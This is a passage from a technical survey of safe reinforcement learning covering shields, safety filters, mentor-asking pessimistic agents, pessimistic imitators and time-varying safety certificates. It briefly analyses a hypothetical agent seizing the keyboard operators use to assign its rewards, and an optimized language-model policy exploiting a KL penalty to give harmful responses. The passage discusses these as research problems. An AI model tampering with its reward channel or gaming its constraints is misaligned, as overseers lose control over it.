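| PointGoal2 | Hazard zones and fragile vases | Motor strength |
| RaceCar | Obstacles and the edge of the arena | No tyre–ground interaction in training |
| CartpoleSwingup | Position of the cart | Pole length and motor strength |
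| WalkerWalk | Joint speeds | Torso length and motor strength |
| HumanoidWalk | Joint positions | Friction and motor strength |

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a standard primal-dual method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. CRPO and the primal-dual method are both designed for CMDPs and don't guarantee safety during learning. All the methods started from the same prior policies. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within budget. The experiments used five random seeds and usually estimated costs by averaging 128 episodes, which can hide rare, severe violations.

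In a vision test, the agent had to swing up a pole using only small greyscale images. SOOPER met the safety limit and came close to the best possible reward. In an offline test, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps of PointGoal1, an easier navigation task. SOOPER safely improved on that policy and did better than all three competitors.

The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, with delays in its controls and position measurements. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its simulator-trained prior policy and kept the measured cost within budget. In another test, it safely improved a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of real driving data. The cost of touching a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the budget limited how hard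 the car hit tyres but did not forbid contact. The results are good for learning on hardware, but they come from one small car on one course.

In further simulations with the goal in PointGoal1 halved in size, an agent that started from the prior policy but used emergency braking as its backup stayed safe and learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that started from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes, even one that had the prior policy as its backup. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore comes from starting with a useful policy. In other simulations, randomly disturbing each control by up to an eighth of its full range in either direction didn't cause violations, although the prior policies had never trained with such disturbances.

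### How interventions shape what the agent learns

When a backup intervenes, the learner gets no data on what its own action would have done. Its data therefore cover only actions the checker permits, which can cause lock-in if the checker is too pessimistic. SAILR's loss of up to 20 in the example comes from this missing data. Wagener and colleagues suggest using new data to improve the risk estimate, which can change which actions are permitted. SOOPER also deliberately collects data for this purpose, but it can learn about blocked actions only if its model generalizes to them from actions it has taken.

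The learner also needs a value for the action it proposed. Suppose it proposes an unsafe shortcut, the backup takes over and earns 5, and the learner could have earned 4 by choosing a safe route itself.

| Method | Value of proposing the shortcut | What the learner prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Shield, with the reward from the replacement | 5 | Shortcut |
| SAILR | −1 | Safe route |
| SOOPER | At most 5 | Shortcut, if the pessimistic estimate is above 4 |

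With the first method, the learner relies on the shield to turn its unsafe proposals into good actions. This earns the most reward while the shield is present, but without it the same policy takes the shortcut. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalizing each unsafe proposal, but they warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on in both cases. In their larger grid world, the only learner that found the best path was shielded, received no penalties, and ranked three actions at a time so that the shield could pick the first safe one.

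SAILR gives up 1 unit of reward in the example to get a policy that doesn't need the backup. That trade is worthwhile if the backup needs resources that won't be available after training, such as a powerful computer or a human operator. SOOPER keeps its prior policy in place, so its safety results apply to the learner and the prior policy together. In tests on two tasks, the prior policy took over less often as training went on. When simulated episodes no longer ended at a takeover, the learner received no signal that its actions would trigger one, and it kept incurring high costs.

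### When the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield offers no protection once the environment does something its abstraction rules out. If the tank sprang a leak and lost 3 litres in a second, for example, the shield would permit every action from then on. In the game that defines the shield, the controller only has to be safe in environments that fit the abstraction, so it automatically wins once an observation contradicts the abstraction. Engineers can add an alarm or switch to a backup when this happens, but the proof doesn't cover what follows.

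A predictive filter can fail before any observation shows that its model is wrong. Suppose the road in the car example is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared. After the filter approves the first second at full speed, the car needs 67 metres to stop and has 50. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at 10 metres per second. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small deviations from the model can make a filter fail. They add a second planning problem that steers the system back towards states from which the original filter works. This problem treats the limits on the state as soft, so it always has a solution. The method helps when a system can survive a brief violation of those limits, but not when the violation is a collision.

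Work on both kinds of check continues. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) concerns filters that use learned neural-network models. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with safety rules that have adjustable parameters. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with repairing a shield's specification while preserving liveness, the requirement that the system eventually achieves something. Liveness matters because a shield that only prevents harm can satisfy its rules by keeping the agent from ever finishing its task.

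### When the backup can't recover

A backup controller must take over while it can still succeed. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Some methods avoid this problem by assuming that an emergency stop is always available. Wendl and colleagues criticize one such method, MASE, because its stop action has to work in every state. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall.

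SAILR requires only that the backup is likely to be safe from the starting state. If the robot happens to reach a state where the backup is useless, SAILR's rule lets the learner act, which may be the best remaining option but isn't safe. SOOPER's rule switches to the prior policy even in states that policy can't handle, and its guarantee then depends on the assumption that no other policy could have incurred a lower cost. Designers should test a backup from the states the learner actually reaches, because a backup that is safe from the start of an episode may never have had to recover from the learner's mistakes.

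### When nobody resets the system

SOOPER learns in episodes, and after each one the agent starts again from a new state with a full budget. A robot working on its own may get neither the reset nor the full budget. Its backup controller might stop it in a corner, where it is safe but can't continue, and somebody would have to move it before it could learn more.

The budget also becomes hard to interpret. In SOOPER's theory, discounting makes later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs up to 1 per step, the discounted costs after step 459 total less than 1. An agent with one unit of budget left at that point could incur the maximum cost at every later step and still satisfy the constraint. If designers counted all costs equally and gave the agent a lifetime budget of 10, a prior policy with an average cost of 0.001 per step would use it up in 10,000 steps. Renewing the budget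 at regular intervals would avoid both problems, but the prior policy would then have to be safe from whatever state the previous interval ended in. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

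## Pessimistic agents that ask a mentor

A learner misses data when a backup controller intervenes. A mentor can provide some of that data by taking actions that the agent would never have risked, so that the agent sees the results. The agent can then stay pessimistic without lock-in, as long as the mentor tries the actions worth learning about.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that maximizes worst-case reward and leaves exploration to a mentor. They want it to avoid failures that its designers haven't foreseen and therefore can't write into a cost function or a shield's rules. As in the theorem on asymptotically optimal agents, the environment doesn't have to be an MDP and may contain traps.

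### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history and the next action. It has a second prior over models of the mentor's policy. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates its beliefs about the world from everything it has observed, and its beliefs about the mentor from the actions the mentor has chosen.
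2. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a share $\beta$. These models form the set $\mathcal M^\beta$.
3. It finds the policy that does best in the worst of these models:
$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta} V^\pi_\nu.$$
4. It samples one world-model and one mentor-model from its beliefs, and calculates the value $X$ that this mentor would achieve in this world. It compares $X$ with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own policy.
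5. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, it asks the mentor to choose the action. Otherwise it follows $\pi^\beta$.

Suppose the agent has only two policies, a familiar route and a shortcut, and considers four world-models. Values run from 0 to 1, as before.

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar route | Value of shortcut |
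|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.95$, the set contains the first three models. The worst case is 0.4 for the familiar route and 0.1 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the familiar route. With $\beta = 0.85$, it would consider only the first two models and take the shortcut.

If the agent samples model 1 and a mentor who takes the shortcut, then $X$ is 0.9 and $Y$ is 0.4. The gap of 0.5 gives it a 25% chance of asking. If it assigns equal probability to the mentor taking either route, its overall chance of asking is about 13%. Suppose it asks, the mentor takes the shortcut, and the result is one-tenth as likely under models 3 and 4 as under models 1 and 2. Models 1 and 2 then have a total probability of 98.9%, which is enough to fill the set, and the agent takes the shortcut itself from then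 on.

### Matching the mentor while asking less

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's priors include the true world-model $\mu$ and the mentor's true policy, and that the real rewards stay above some positive minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually has at least as high a value as the mentor's. They also prove that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero.

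The proof shows how the mentor prevents lock-in. Suppose the mentor's policy remained clearly more valuable than the agent's. The agent would keep sampling world-models in which the mentor's policy has this advantage, so it would keep asking the mentor with at least some fixed probability. Each time it asked, it would gain data about what the mentor's policy achieves, and world-models that mispredict those data would lose their probability. Eventually, even the worst model in the set would assign the mentor's policy nearly its true value, and the agent would adopt that policy or one with a better worst case.

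This guarantee doesn't extend to policies better than the mentor's. If the mentor in the example never takes the shortcut, the agent may never get the data that would rule out model 3.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The third result concerns events that have never happened. An event $E$ can be any set of histories ending in an action, as long as a program can recognize them within certain limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter prove that

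$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event.

The proof imagines a world-model $\mu_E$ that matches the true one until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. This reverses the imagined heaven that forces an asymptotically optimal agent to try everything. The argument goes as follows:

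1. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ predict every observation equally well. The data can't favour either one, so the probability of $\mu_E$ stays at $c_E$ times that of $\mu$.
2. The agent's belief in the true model rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to a fraction $1/c$ of its prior value is at most $1/c$.
3. The models outside the set have a total probability below $1-\beta$. If $\mu_E$ has a higher probability than that, it must be in the set.
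4. In $\mu_E$, any policy that causes $E$ immediately has a value of zero, so its worst-case value is also zero. The agent chooses a policy with a positive worst case, or asks the mentor if there is none.

If $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is one in a million, 99% assurance requires $1-\beta$ to be at most 0.01 times one in a million, so $\beta$ must be at least $1 - 10^{-8}$. Designers can lower the required $\beta$ by letting the mentor act alone at first, because the resulting data raise $w(\mu)$, the probability of the true model. If $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ both start at one in a thousand and the data raise $w(\mu)$ to one half, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 is enough.

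Two corollaries follow. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided that a program can recognize such actions within the limits. An unprecedented event also can't be useful to the agent as a means to reward, because the agent's worst-case value after the event is zero.

Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning, informally, to an agent that could seize the keyboard on which an operator types its rewards. One world-model may predict high reward for seizing it, while another predicts that reward depends on whether the operators are satisfied. If both models are in the set, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value. They say they haven't settled the matter.

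### What the theorem leaves exposed

The designers don't need to describe $E$ to the agent, but the required $\beta$ depends on $c_E$, which they can't calculate for an event they haven't thought of. With a prior that favours short programs, $c_E$ is about one in a billion if recognizing the event takes 30 extra bits of program. For any fixed $\beta$, some events are too complicated for the guarantee to cover. The agent needs this gap to function, because every step it takes creates a history that has never occurred before, and if it avoided every unprecedented event, it could do nothing without the mentor.

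The theorem applies equally to good and bad unprecedented events. An agent with a high $\beta$ will leave a first successful repair to the mentor, just as it would a first explosion, if the event is simple enough to describe. Raising $\beta$ also enlarges the set of models, which can lower the worst-case value $Y$ but never raise it, so the agent asks the mentor at least as often.

A mentor can still cause the event. If each request carries a 0.1% chance that the mentor does serious harm, the chance over 200 requests is 18%. If the agent survives the event and keeps receiving rewards, those rewards refute $\mu_E$, and the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect the agent to avoid causing the event again. Still, Cohen and Hutter have a good reason for asking the mentor to act rather than to veto the agent's proposals. A person may fail to recognize that a complicated sequence of actions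 leads to disaster, but is unlikely to carry it out unprompted.

The guarantees about reward and asking are asymptotic and give no rate of convergence. For example, a probability of asking that falls as $1/\log t$ tends to zero, but still leads to about 79,000 requests in the first million steps. The agent also needs far too much computation to run in practice. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error tolerance of 0.1, the published algorithm plans 22 steps ahead. With two actions and four possible combinations of observation and reward, it must evaluate about $7\times10^{19}$ histories before each action.

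All three results also assume that the agent's initial set of world-models includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter use a very large set to make this assumption more plausible, which is one reason their agent requires so much computation.

### Why the agent isn't an imitator

An agent that only imitated its mentor could also reach the mentor's level while asking less often. Cohen and Hutter use a coin-flip example to show that their agent does more than imitate. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. They prove that, for every $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half, so an observer who watched for long enough could tell it apart from the mentor.

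The reason is that the agent's value has to approach at least 0.75, the mentor's average, from every point in the history. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating between tails and heads is worth only 0.737 whenever tails comes next. An agent that plays tails must then play heads more than half the time. The proof guarantees only about 51% heads in this case, which distinguishes the agent from an imitator but doesn't show that it does much better.

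Cohen and Hutter's argument for larger gains is informal. They expect an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ to exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real given its observations, and suggest people very often overlook such patterns. This is plausible, but the safety theorem may need a much higher $\beta$. With $\beta = 1 - 10^{-8}$, the agent could reliably exploit only patterns with less than a one in 100 million chance of being coincidence, and people probably overlook far fewer of those.

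### Asking in order to learn

Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, in their paper on asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee asks when it expects to learn from the mentor, whether or not the mentor seems likely to earn more. It measures information gain by the KL divergence between its beliefs after and before a stretch of $m$ steps under the mentor's control. These include its beliefs about the mentor's policy. For each length $m$, Mentee divides the information gain it expects from the next $m$ steps by $m$, multiplies the result by a constant $\eta$ that sets how readily it asks, and caps the score at 1. It then averages this score over the current step and the $m-1$ steps before it. If $A_m$ is that average, its probability of asking is

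$$\sum_{m\ge1}\frac{A_m}{m(m+1)}.$$

The weights $1/(m(m+1))$ add up to 1. Including recent values of the expected gain gives the agent some chance of letting the mentor act for several steps in a row, which matters if the agent needs that many steps to learn something.

Mentee also performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and its probability of asking tends to zero. The probability tends to zero because Mentee's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty. If the probability kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would expect to gain a fixed amount of information infinitely often, and the total would exceed that finite amount.

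In simulations on the ten-by-ten grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than this mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The mentor never entered a trap, so the test doesn't show how Mentee performs with a mentor that makes mistakes.

When Mentee chooses its own actions, it maximizes expected reward, with no pessimism. In the four-model example, the shortcut has an expected value of 0.79 and the familiar route 0.49, so Mentee would take the shortcut whenever it didn't ask, despite a 10% chance that the shortcut is bad. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalization could lead it to destruction in this way, so only its exploration is as safe as the mentor.

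### Delegation with a regret bound

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives convergence rates as well as limits, but requires stronger assumptions. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each combining a finite MDP with a mentor policy. Under every hypothesis, the mentor never enters a trap and takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$.

The agent samples a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a number of steps. Before each action, it checks that, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor has some chance of taking that action in that state. If not, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the mentor. In Kosoy's two-action trap example, one delegation is enough, because the mentor's choice reveals which action is safe. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls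 below a threshold, so that remote possibilities don't keep causing it to delegate.

With $\alpha = 1-\gamma$, the regret is of order $\alpha^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $\alpha^{-1/4}$. At a discount factor of 0.9999, or a horizon of about 10,000 steps, the regret is 1,000 and the number of delegations is 10, ignoring constants. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so the agent has to do better than a mentor who is safe but mostly mediocre. Always delegating would not guarantee low regret, because in a bandit without traps even a mentor who picks arms at random meets the conditions.

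The constants in the regret bound are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, the mentor takes a best action at least 10% of the time, and a recoverable mistake loses about one step's reward. Even if the unspecified constant were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing until the horizon exceeded about 55 million steps. The designer also has to choose the discount factor in advance, because the agent's settings depend on it.

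### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over world-models. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

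The main assumption, local generalization, lets the agent carry an answer over to similar inputs. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, and $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the payoff of action $y$ in round $t$, then

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. For instance, the inputs between 0 and 1 could be divided into 10,000 equal sections, with a coin toss deciding which of two actions is safe in each. With $L = 1$, a wrong action adds at most a 0.005% risk. But an agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. If inputs are spread evenly, it makes about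 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 0.0025% each, which leaves about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary online setting. For some of these classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in any small region. Plaut and colleagues combine two rules. The agent asks at random with a small probability, and uses the answers to shift weight towards policies that agree with the mentor. It also asks whenever its chosen policy proposes an action that the mentor hasn't taken for any nearby input. The first rule limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how much harm each mistake does.

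When inputs have $n$ dimensions, regret after $T$ rounds shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one dimension, the agent would make about 100,000 requests in a million rounds, or 10% of rounds. With ten dimensions, it would make requests in 72% of those rounds, and the rate wouldn't fall to 10% until round $10^{42}$. The algorithm may also have to track an enormous number of candidate policies, so avoiding Bayesian inference doesn't make it practical.

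The table compares the four approaches.

| Agent | When it asks | Compared with | Bound on asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might beat its worst case | Mentor, in the limit | Probability tends to 0 |
| Mentee | It expects to gain information | Mentor, in the limit | Probability tends to 0 |
| Kosoy | An action might be a trap | Best policy | Order $\alpha^{-1/4}$ |
| Plaut and colleagues | The input is unfamiliar, or at random | Mentor, over $T$ rounds | About $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ |

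Kosoy's bound on requests is by far the lowest, but it requires a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Plaut and colleagues' assumptions are easier to believe for a physical system with a few measured inputs, where engineers can judge whether similar situations call for similar actions. Their 2024 paper doesn't cover reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and leaves this as an open problem. Plaut and other co-authors studied irreversible dynamics in the 2025 paper that describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

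### Imitators that can decline to act

Later work applies pessimism to the model of the mentor instead of the model of the world. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines the KL penalty that keeps a language model near its reference policy. Developers would like to penalize distance from a trusted person's behaviour, but they have only a learned prediction of it. Cohen and colleagues argue that when a Bayesian imitator makes this prediction, the KL constraint no longer reliably controls the agent.

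For example, suppose the trusted person would never give a certain harmful response, but the imitator assigns a 1% probability to a model in which they give it half the time. The imitator then gives the response a probability of 0.5%. A policy that always gives the response has a KL divergence of only 5.3 from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the trusted person. If the response earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty for diverging from the imitator, the optimized policy will give it.

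As a replacement, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses a pessimistic imitator that Cohen and other co-authors developed in 2022. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Cohen and colleagues summarize this principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the example, one plausible model never gives the harmful response, so the imitator assigns that response zero probability and the penalty is infinite. If the imitator considers enough models, the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the trusted person's actual policy.

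These lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1. If one model of the person gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another reverses them, each action's lowest probability is 30%, leaving 40% unassigned. There may then be no ordinary policy close to the imitator, so Cohen and colleagues let the optimized policy refuse to choose an action. This suits a system that can wait for a person to answer. A car at speed has to keep acting while it waits, so it would still need a backup controller.

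## How safety certificates go out of date

As the wet-road example showed, a backup controller can stop a car in time only if the brakes work as well as its engineers assumed. The methods described so far all rely on some kind of safety certificate, a proof or bound showing that an action or policy is safe, based on past data and assumptions. Most of these methods also assume that old measurements remain accurate.

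### Bounds that can only tighten

OptPess-LP counts every visit the agent has made, and its cost penalty shrinks as the counts grow. Liu and colleagues define the problem with a single unknown cost function and a single set of transition probabilities, and the safe baseline's known cost is its cost in that same environment.

Suppose arm A has a cost budget of 0.25 per pull and has averaged 0.10 over 900 pulls. A part then breaks, and the true cost jumps to 0.60. After 100 more pulls, the average has risen only to 0.15, while the half-width from the two-arm example has narrowed from 0.045 to 0.043. The agent's upper bound on the cost is now 0.19, less than a third of the true cost. It takes 254 pulls after the break for the bound to exceed the budget.

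SafeOpt can take even longer to detect a change, because it intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so a lower bound can rise but never fall. In the controller example, the first test at a gain of 0 gave a lower bound of 1.8 and certified every gain up to 1.8. If wear later cuts the score at 0 to 1.0, a new test gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2, which supports gains only up to 0.8. But the lower bound stays at 1.8, so SafeOpt still certifies every gain up to 1.8.

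Engineers also use control barrier functions, which restrict a system's inputs so that its state stays inside a safe region. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA-CBF* that in the standard robust adaptive version, the set of plausible parameters shrinks as measurements accumulate and doesn't grow again when the dynamics change.

Backups can go out of date in the same way. A predictive safety filter can fall back on the rest of its last successful plan, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this conditional on exact dynamics. SOOPER's prior policy must likewise stay within budget in the current environment. In all these cases, the agent is still pessimistic after the environment changes, but its pessimism is based on the old environment.

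### How long a margin lasts

The simplest repair is to let certificates expire. Suppose an option's safety margin, the amount by which it clears the safety threshold, can fall by at most $L$ per step. A margin of $m$ measured $s$ steps ago is then worth at least

$$m - Ls,$$

and the certificate expires after $m/L$ steps. A margin of 0.5 with a drift of 0.01 lasts 50 steps. If the true drift is 0.02, the margin may be gone after 25 steps, and the agent trusts the option for another 25.

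This limits how many options an agent can keep certified. If each measurement restores a margin of 0.5 for one option, and the agent takes one measurement per step, it can return to each of 50 options just in time. A fifty-first option's certificate would expire before the agent could measure it again. If each option needs four measurements because of noise, the limit falls to 12.

Noise also puts a floor under the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent tests a single option at every step and averages the last $n$ results. A larger $n$ reduces the noise, but under steady drift the average lags the current value by $L(n-1)/2$. With the half-width from the two-arm example, the total error is at most

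$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{L(n-1)}{2}.$$

For a drift of 0.01, this margin is smallest at 26 results, where it is 0.39. With a cost budget of 0.25, the agent couldn't certify even an action whose observed cost was always zero. If the drift were one hundred times slower, the smallest margin would still be 0.085.

The agent can exceed the limit of 50 if it generalizes between options. Suppose the options are gains again, and the score changes by at most 1 per unit of gain at any one time. A test that restores a margin of 0.5 at one gain also leaves a margin of at least 0.3 at a gain 0.2 away, which lasts at least 30 steps. The agent can keep the most gains certified by cycling through tests at 25 gains, each of which covers the gains within 0.25 of it until its next test. Together they cover 12.5 units of gain, or 1,250 settings if the controller adjusts in steps of 0.01. If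 the agent also knew that wear lowers every score by the same amount, it could update all the scores from a single test, but it would then miss a fault that affects only a few settings.

### TVSafeOpt

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of expiry into SafeOpt. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, makes time an input to the Gaussian process, so old measurements barely reduce uncertainty about the present. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) had already made time an input for agents that move between states. For one constraint, Li and colleagues used a time scale of 15 steps. With that time scale and a prior standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation at an exactly measured point grows from 0 to 0.80 after 15 steps and 0.99 after 30.

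TVSafeOpt also widens each old interval by the drift limit before intersecting it with the new one. The lower bound becomes

$$\ell_t(x) = \max\big\{\ell_{t-1}(x) - L(t-1),\;\; \mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)\big\}.$$

This is SafeOpt's rule when $L = 0$, and the bound can then only rise. A positive $L$ makes the bound decay until new data support it. To certify an input, the agent subtracts one more $L(t)$, along with the usual allowance for distance from a certified input. The safe set can therefore shrink, and can lose even the inputs the designer supplied at the start. If the set becomes empty, the algorithm stops, so a machine that has to keep running would need a fallback.

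Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified input is safe at every step. The proof requires a valid drift limit for each step, a limit on how sharply the score varies between inputs, and SafeOpt's bound on the function's complexity, extended to cover how the function changes over time.

The proof of near-optimal reward covers only a period in which the problem has stopped changing. Even then, the sum of all the drift limits counts as extra measurement error. In the controller example, 40 steps with a drift limit of 0.01 each add 0.4 to a measurement error of 0.2, so the guarantee no longer covers the peak.

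The first experiment used a simulated safe region, a disc that slides one unit away and back every 50 steps. The starting point was unsafe at steps 30 and 170, and TVSafeOpt removed it from the safe set while SafeOpt kept it. TVSafeOpt's total regret was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's.

In the second experiment, the algorithms divided gas flow among three simulated compressors as demand, pressure conditions and wear changed. The comparison included a conventional method that approximates the compressors' operating limits with straight lines. The table gives TVSafeOpt's results relative to the other two methods.

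| Measure | Against SafeOpt | Against the conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe settings in the safe set | 73.9% fewer | 97.6% fewer |
| Share of the truly safe region covered | 40.0% lower | 61.4% lower |
| Total regret | 74.9% higher | 208.1% higher |

These counts cover all the settings that each method certified, most of which it never tried. TVSafeOpt still certified about a quarter as many unsafe settings as SafeOpt. Under the theorem's assumptions, it would have certified none with high probability, so those assumptions probably didn't hold for the compressors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the drift and smoothness limits are hard to estimate, and they give a practical version that relies on the Gaussian process instead, which makes the choice of time scale critical. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, warns that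 safety depends heavily on such choices and cites violations that occurred when researchers chose badly.

### Resetting after a surprise

An agent can also keep its certificates until new data contradict them. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) proposes ETSO, an algorithm that runs SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds and then keeps using the best controller it has found. In both phases, it compares the measured performance with the Gaussian process's prediction after every round. If the two differ by more than a threshold, ETSO returns to a backup controller and discards all data except the latest result. It then sets a new safety limit from the backup's measured performance and starts exploring again.

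The threshold rises with the model's uncertainty about the setting being tested. With plausible values for the other terms, a result must differ from the prediction by about 0.32 to cross the threshold when the model's standard deviation at that setting is 0.1, but by only 0.05 when it is 0.01. SafeOpt deliberately tests uncertain settings, so ETSO is least sensitive to change while it explores.

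Holzapfel and colleagues prove that ETSO stays safe if four conditions hold:

- The environment stays the same for some minimum time between changes.
- The trigger detects every change that matters.
- The controller in use at the moment of change doesn't cause a failure before the agent can react.
- The backup is safe both before and after every change.

The proof is short because these conditions turn the problem into a series of fixed environments, and SafeOpt's guarantee applies in each one.

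They tested ETSO by tuning four gains of a small drone's position controller. In simulation, changing the flight path within a horizontal plane made little difference to performance, and ETSO correctly didn't reset. When the new path also varied in altitude, ETSO reset and then outperformed both versions of SafeOpt, one that explored for 15 rounds and one that never stopped exploring. In a third test, the researchers cut the gains of the drone's separate attitude controller to 65% of their original values. The SafeOpt version that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs, while ETSO and the other version never crashed.

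On the real drone, the researchers cut the attitude gains to 40%. Each version of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs, and ETSO crashed in none. That difference could easily be luck, and ten runs without a crash are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The simulation is stronger evidence that old certificates can be dangerous. The hardware crashes also suggest that an agent isn't necessarily safe just because it has stopped exploring, although Holzapfel and colleagues attribute them partly to one round's settings affecting the next.

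*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) applies related ideas to medical treatment. It includes a version of SafeOpt for abrupt changes, takes the standard of care as a safe fallback, and considers gradual drift among patients as a separate scenario.

### Forgetting on a schedule

AL-Sunni and colleagues describe a safety filter that needs no separate step to detect changes. It keeps a bank of candidate models, such as ones for different winds and payloads, and scores each by its prediction errors over a recent window. It allows only inputs that satisfy the safety condition under every model whose error is within a tolerance of the lowest. Once the window has moved past a change, data from before the change no longer affect the filter.

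Suppose the window is ten steps long and each wrong prediction adds 1 to a model's error. At the moment of change, the old model has an error of 0 and the new one an error of 10. With a tolerance of 0, the filter excludes the new model for the first four steps. With a tolerance of 6, it includes the new model after two steps. Only a tolerance of 10 includes the new model from the start, but it also keeps every other model in the bank, however bad its predictions.

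The safety theorem requires that, at every step, the bank contains a model that does not overestimate safety and the tolerance is large enough to retain that model. Some input must also satisfy all the retained models. For systems in which an input affects safety only after several steps, the theorem also limits how abruptly the dynamics can change. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose the tolerance by experiment because the controller can't calculate the required value. In the example above, the theorem would apply at the moment of change only if the controller kept the full bank, which would remove the benefit of adapting.

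In simulations of a drone with sudden wind reversals and an unknown payload, the filter kept the drone safe and got it to the goal from every random starting point. The adaptive and robust methods it was compared with succeeded in 0% to 88% of runs. In hardware tests on a small drone and a model race car, the filter adapted to wind, a released payload and varying tyre friction.

### Constraints that follow a forecast

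Three 2026 papers by Timofey Tomashevskiy propose changing the constraints before the environment changes. All three rely on a "context", which summarizes current conditions such as traffic density, and on a forecast of that context. Their main tests use a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, combines three kinds of constraint in a method called LILAC+. The first adjusts limits, such as following distance, to the forecast context. The second tightens these limits if conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. The third divides the remaining cost budget among future steps and allows less per step when the forecast is risky. For example, a budget of 10 over 100 steps allows 0.10 per step, and the formula might cut this to 0.04 when heavy traffic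 is forecast.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
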